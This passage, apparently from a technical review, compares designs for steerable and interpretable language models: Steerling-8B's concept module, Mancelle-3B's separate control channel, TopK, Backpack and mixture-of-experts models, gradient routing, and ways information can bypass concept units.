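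Much of the apparent effect of editing the concepts was probably ordinary variation between the model's replies. The setting that corrected 17 misses set the hazard concepts to zero, but nearly all the concepts were already close to zero, so it should have changed little. The model had caught 36% of the hazards. If it had just sampled a new reply to each case, we would expect it to catch about 36% of the hazards it had missed and miss about 64% of those it had caught. With the random edits, it caught 31% of the hazards it had missed and missed 62% of those it had caught.

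Steerling-8B was also barely better than chance at the task before any edits, and Basu and colleagues edited only the concept module, not earlier layers. The test still shows that naming a network's concepts doesn't make its errors easy to correct. In the same study, they steered Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no concept module, with a difference-of-means vector. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections.

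The module seems to reduce capability only slightly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used several times as much training compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. A better comparison uses pairs of smaller models, trained with and without the module over a wide range of compute budgets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone to 4% in Steerling-8B.

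### A separate channel for control

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the control input outside the text stream. In their model, Mancelle-3B, an encoder reads a list of features that the text should or shouldn't have. A decoder then writes the text while attending to the encoder's vectors, which it can't change.

The list draws on 844 features, which the researchers made by grouping features from a sparse autoencoder trained on another model. During pretraining, they split documents into segments of about 128 tokens and gave the encoder some features that were present in each segment and some that were absent. They also spliced segments together so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next. This matters because a decoder that can predict the next segment perfectly well from the text so far has no reason to use the channel. If $C$ is the earlier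 text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ the features, the channel can lower the loss by at most

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C),$$

which is the information that the features add to the text. Splicing increases this quantity.

Castillo and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and a certain next word has a probability of 0.2 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far. If the text makes Wikipedia 90% likely, the word gets a probability of 0.181. If an adversary adds a few sentences that make Reddit 90% likely, the word's probability falls to 0.029. A model that receives Wikipedia as the source through a separate channel gives the word a probability of 0.2 in both cases. In a real model, the probability given the source still depends on the earlier text,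 so the channel blocks only one of the ways text can counteract steering.

The separation also depends on the operator setting the features. When the operator leaves them unset, the decoder predicts the next segment's features from the text and feeds them back to the encoder, so the text indirectly influences the channel.

Castillo and colleagues report that Mancelle-3B steers more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, and stays fluent. They describe its steering as competitive with that of the stronger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and its resistance to adversarial prompts as much higher, although Mancelle-3B was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. In the fairest comparison, a 400-million-parameter version with the channel was easier to steer and more robust than an ordinary decoder with the same size and training recipe. This is better evidence for building in control than the Steerling-8B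 tests, because the two models differ mainly in architecture.

Operators still have to express what they want as a setting of the 844 features. A learned method translates a one-sentence description into such a setting. On new concepts, its settings had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to settings fitted from labelled text, compared with 0.03 for simply matching descriptions.

### Other ways to divide up a network

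Concept bottlenecks began in 2020 as classifiers that predicted concepts from the input and then predicted the label from those concepts alone. Later generative versions added unnamed concepts because no fixed list can describe everything in a text or image. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to text generation. To get text about sport, for example, the operator sets the "sport" neuron to a high value. The neurons' accuracy at detecting their concepts was less than one percentage point below that of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned for the task, but, as with probes, a neuron that detects a concept accurately may not steer it effectively.

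A designer can also encourage separate units without choosing in advance what each one represents. *TopK Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that responded to a narrow range of meanings and added a constant to one of them at every position. Raising a neuron associated with work made a story that began "Once upon a time" turn to the subject of work. The evidence consists of examples. The operator also has to find the right neuron after training, just as they would have to find an ordinary steering vector.

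Backpack language models, from 2023, give each word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, which often correspond to the word's different senses. The final activation is a weighted sum of the vectors of all the words so far, so an operator can shrink one sense of one word and calculate the exact effect on the next token. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so the editable part doesn't determine which senses matter in a given context. Madsen and colleagues note that these models, like other earlier designs of this kind, are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

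Gradient routing divides the network during training. The developer chooses which examples update which part of it. For example, if texts about computer viruses update only one block of neurons, the developer can later switch off that block to remove the network's knowledge of viruses. However, the other neurons may still learn something about viruses from unlabelled texts. The block can also pick up general skills from the virus texts, and switching it off then weakens those too.

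In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An operator can steer the model by forcing the router to use or avoid certain experts. This requires no change to training, but the experts usually haven't been assigned to concepts, so the operator has to find the relevant ones by comparing which experts the router chooses on contrasting prompts. The operator also can't choose the direction in which an expert changes the activation, because each expert's output depends on the activation it receives. All the experts share attention and the residual stream, which can carry the same information as the experts.

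### Whether modularity helps

Weak links between modules confine side effects, but they make it harder to control one module through another. Suppose two modules each hold one number, which by default carries over unchanged through ten layers. At each layer, a fraction $s$ of the first module's value is added to the second's. The operator can adjust only the first module's value, once per layer.

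The minimum-energy plan for raising the first module by 1 pushes by 0.1 at each layer, for a total energy of 0.1. Early pushes leak into the second module over more layers than later ones, and all the pushes together raise it by $4.5s$. Moving the second module by 1 instead takes a minimum energy of $1/(285s^2)$, or $1/(82.5s^2)$ if the first module has to end where it began.

| Leak per layer | Side effect of raising module 1 by 1 | Energy to raise module 2 by 1 | Same, with module 1 held |
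|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 35 | 121 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 3,500 | 12,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the leak makes the side effect ten times smaller, but steering the second module then takes a hundred times as much energy. Giving the second module its own input would bring that energy back to 0.1. Modularity therefore suits a designer who knows in advance which modules operators will want to steer.

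Coordinated steering can also prevent the side effect without weak links. The operator raises the first module mostly with late pushes and cancels the leak with smaller early pushes of the opposite sign, so the second module ends exactly where it started. This takes an energy of 0.35 regardless of the leak's size. With weak links, however, the operator doesn't need a model of the network accurate enough to plan those pushes.

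In brain networks, modularity was a poor guide to controllability. Patankar and colleagues measured how evenly each region's connections were spread over the network's modules. Regions with more evenly spread connections took less energy to activate, with a correlation of $-0.81$. But that correlation shrank to $-0.05$ after correcting for each region's total connection strength, which had a correlation of $-0.998$ with activation energy.

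Some links between modularity and other measures of controllability remained after the correction. The correlation between average controllability and the strength of a region's connections within its own module went from 0.24 before the correction to $-0.53$ after it. These relationships also changed with the distribution of connection weights.

The more consistent predictor was weighted subgraph centrality, which adds up the strengths of all the paths that leave a region and return to it, with less weight on longer paths. For average controllability, there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If region $i$ is the only input and $A$ is symmetric, then

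$$\text{trace}(W) = \sum_{t} (A^{2t})_{ii},$$

and each term adds up the return paths of length $2t$. The two measures therefore count many of the same paths, so the result is partly built into the definitions.

Activations pass through a stack of layers only once, so the stack has no such return paths. The closest equivalent is the layer gain, the total strength of all the paths from the point where the operator intervenes to the readout. The lesson for designers from the brain study is to measure this gain directly rather than assume that a more modular network will be easier to control.

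### How information can bypass the concept units

The main objection to built-in concepts is that a network can carry the same information somewhere else. Steerling-8B offers it three routes. The most direct is the residual. Since $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, the sum that the module passes on is

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h.$$

In normal use, the module passes on the original activation unchanged, so all the information in that activation can still reach the output. An edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recomputing the residual would cancel the edit exactly.

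Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on this route by randomly dropping the residual during training. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. However, when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without any residual, its accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning was about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with one. A strict bottleneck therefore noticeably reduced accuracy, at least at that size.

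Information can also bypass the named concepts through the unnamed ones. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module supplies 88% of the total size of the contributions to each logit, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 0.1, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, the module's share is 89%, but the named concepts supply only 1%. An operator who suppresses a named concept may also leave a copy of it among the unnamed ones. The penalty on overlap is intended to prevent such copies, but the measured overlap nearly doubled when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

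The third route, which researchers call concept leakage, runs through the named concepts themselves. If the strength of "sports" also encodes a person's gender, editing "sports" changes the information about gender too. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted strengths with the true labels during pretraining. In a smaller model, they phased out the true labels. Scores on capability benchmarks stayed the same, but a judge's rating of how well each concept's vector matched its name was 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept using the labels half the time.

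A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept strengths to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because each active one adds a term to the logits and adding concept vectors changes the text. But their effect on a particular decision may still be small.

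Basu and colleagues argue that the concepts contribute negligibly, since 99.92% of the strengths were below 0.01, but this doesn't follow. The remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27 at a time, and the final design uses at most 32 at each position.

A more direct test would remove a named concept, then check whether a probe could still find it in $\hat u + \varepsilon$ and whether the model's behaviour still depended on it. The same test would work for a block of neurons created by gradient routing or for a set of experts. For Mancelle-3B, the corresponding test is to make the features conflict with the earlier text and see which the output follows. Castillo and colleagues did something close to this with adversarial prompts.
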